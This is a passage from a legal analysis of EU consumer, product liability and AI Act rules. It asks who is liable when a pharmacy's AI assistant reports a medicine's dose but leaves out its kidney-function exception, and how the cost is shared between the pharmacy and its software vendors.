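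A pharmacy could not defend itself by arguing that only one customer received the answer. In *UPC Magyarország* (2015), a cable company told one customer the wrong end date for a period the customer had paid for. The EU Court of Justice held that this could be a misleading practice even though the mistake was isolated and unintentional and the customer could have found the right date. But the date the company gave was false, so the case doesn't show how the court would treat an answer that gives the correct dose but omits an exception.

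The main difficulty is the requirement that the answer affect a decision about a transaction. Suppose two patients ask how much M to take. One is deciding whether to order it, and the answer may lead to a purchase that the patient would otherwise have discussed with a doctor first. The other already has a box at home and is deciding how many tablets to take. Article 7 could apply to the first patient but probably not to the second, even though the second may be in more immediate danger. A tax office's chatbot would usually fall outside the Directive too, because the office isn't selling anything.

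Consumer law is also better suited to stopping a practice than to compensating someone for an injury. In the Hamm case, a consumer association used the German version of these rules to get an order against the company. Such an association could demand that the pharmacy stop giving doses of M without the kidney rule. EU countries must give individual consumers remedies, including compensation, but the Directive protects people's economic interests and leaves health and safety to other laws.

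### Whether a wrong answer is a defective product

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, covers injuries directly. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. A patient has to prove that the product was defective, that there was damage, and that the defect caused it, but doesn't have to prove negligence. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect or as the law requires.

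Under the new Directive, software counts as a product, including software that people use over the internet, but information does not. The Directive's introduction gives the content of media files and e-books as examples of such information. A retrieval pipeline is software that produces information, so it isn't obvious whether M's answer counts as software or as information.

The closest EU precedent is the *Krone* case of 2021, about a health column in an Austrian newspaper. The column recommended grated horseradish for rheumatic pain and told readers to leave it on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader left it on for about three hours and had a toxic skin reaction. The EU Court of Justice held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the advice was a service and was unrelated to the printed paper as an object. The reader could still rely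 on national rules about negligence or contracts.

*Krone* applied the 1985 directive, but the new directive also distinguishes products from information. A pharmacy could therefore argue that its website is like the newspaper and that the patient was harmed only by reading and following a text.

I find the opposite argument stronger. In *Krone* the advice was wrong when the newspaper received it, and the printing process reproduced it correctly. M's leaflet was right, but the software separated the dose from its exception, which looks like a malfunction in a product whose purpose is to answer questions. The Directive also covers certain digital services that a product needs to work. One of its examples, the traffic data in a navigation system, shows that supplying information can sometimes be part of a product. Until the Court of Justice decides such a case, nobody can be sure that it would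 apply the same reasoning to a written answer.

| | *Krone* | Medicine M |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | Wrong | Correct |
| What reached the reader | The full text | The dose without its exception |
| What delivered the text | A printed newspaper | Software that selects and writes text |
| Product liability | No, under the old directive | Open, under the new one |

Even if M's answer counts as a defect, the Directive covers only death, injury, damage to psychological health, and some losses of property and data. It would not cover a purely financial loss like Moffatt's. A system that the pharmacy launched in November 2026 would also stay under the old directive, unless a later change was substantial enough to make it legally a new product.

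The new rules could help patients most by making evidence easier to obtain. Patients can't inspect the pipeline, but once a patient presents a plausible claim, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective, although the company can try to disprove this. A pharmacy that keeps no logs may therefore find it harder to defend itself than one whose logs show a mistake, because it can't show what its system did.

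### What suppliers owe the deployer

The EU AI Act divides duties along the supply chain, but its terms can confuse people who build retrieval pipelines. A "provider" develops an AI system, or has one developed, and offers it or puts it into use under its own name. A "deployer" uses a system in its work. A pharmacy that assembles a pipeline from a purchased model and a search service can therefore be both. The Munich court likewise described Google as a provider.

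These are the duties that matter most here:

| Who owes it | To whom | What | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of a general-purpose model | Companies that build the model into their systems | Documentation of what the model can and can't do | All such models, except some open-source ones |
| Supplier of components or services | Provider of a high-risk system | Information, technical access and help, under a written agreement | High-risk systems, with an open-source exception |
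| Provider | Deployer | Instructions that cover accuracy and known risks | High-risk systems |
| Deployer | Provider and authorities | Monitoring and reports of serious incidents | High-risk systems |

An ordinary assistant that answers product questions is unlikely to be high-risk. One that recommends a dose based on a patient's kidney function might be, depending on its status under EU rules for medical devices. If the pharmacy's assistant isn't high-risk, the Act doesn't require its search vendor to explain how the retriever handles exceptions. The model's documentation wouldn't help much either, because the model's developer doesn't know how the pharmacy splits its leaflets.

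The Act also doesn't give M's patient a direct claim to compensation. LG München I found that, apart from any rights under other laws, the Act only allowed the publisher to complain to a supervisory authority. The European Commission had proposed a separate directive on liability for AI, but withdrew it in 2025. The Act can still matter in a lawsuit, because under the new product liability rules a court considers whether a product met the safety requirements that applied to it.

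Where the Act has no rule, the contract between the pharmacy and its vendor determines who bears the cost. Standard terms for AI services commonly make the customer responsible for checking the output and limit the vendor's liability, often to the fees for the previous 12 months. Suppose the pharmacy pays the vendor €12,000 a year and has to pay an injured patient €100,000. Under such a limit, it could recover at most €12,000, even if the vendor caused the whole loss. The pharmacy would bear the other €88,000 unless it had insurance.

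The patient never signed this contract, so it can't reduce what the patient may claim from the pharmacy. The pharmacy's own terms of use are unlikely to limit the claim either. EU law treats a term that excludes a business's liability for injuring a consumer as likely to be unfair, and the new Product Liability Directive doesn't allow companies to exclude liability under it.

A larger deployer may be able to negotiate better terms. It could ask for the logs and notice of changes that an internal owner needs, as well as help investigating failures and a higher liability limit for injuries. A small pharmacy usually has to accept the standard terms or choose another vendor. Its best protection may be to keep the assistant from answering dose questions until the pharmacy has tested it on them.

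### One responsible company or several

The reasons for making the deployer the owner of the answer also favour making the deployer liable to the patient. The patient also knows who the deployer is, and can't reasonably be expected to trace an overdose to the component that lost the kidney rule.

If customers cannot recover their losses from the vendor of a faulty component, the vendor may have little reason to repair it. Suppose 100 pharmacies use the same search service, and a flaw in it costs each of them an average of €2,000 a year in claims. The vendor could repair it for €20,000. No single pharmacy would pay €20,000 to save €2,000 a year, although the flaw costs them €200,000 a year in total. If the pharmacies could recover their losses from the vendor, the repair would pay for itself in about five weeks. Customers might also get the flaw repaired by threatening to leave, but only if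 they knew about it and had a better service to switch to.

Making the vendor liable for everything would be just as wasteful. Its search service might also handle recipes, contracts and train timetables, so the vendor can't know which sentence in M's leaflet is dangerous to omit, while a pharmacist can find it in minutes.

The new Product Liability Directive combines the two approaches. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the patient can claim the full amount from any of them, and the companies divide the cost among themselves. The maker of a component is liable if a defect in it made the whole product defective. The company that developed the complete system, or presented it under its own name, is liable as the manufacturer. This seems the best arrangement for patients, because they don't have to locate the fault and can still get paid if one of the companies is bankrupt.

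Shared liability works less well for the deployer when no component failed, as in M's case. The pharmacy then has nobody to recover its money from, so it pays as much as it would under sole liability.

The pharmacy can change this by writing the requirement about linked exceptions into its contract with the search vendor. A result that gave M's dose without its kidney rule would then be a breach, and the pharmacy would have a claim against the vendor. But if the pharmacy had never linked the rule, the vendor would not be in breach, and the pharmacy would have to pay.
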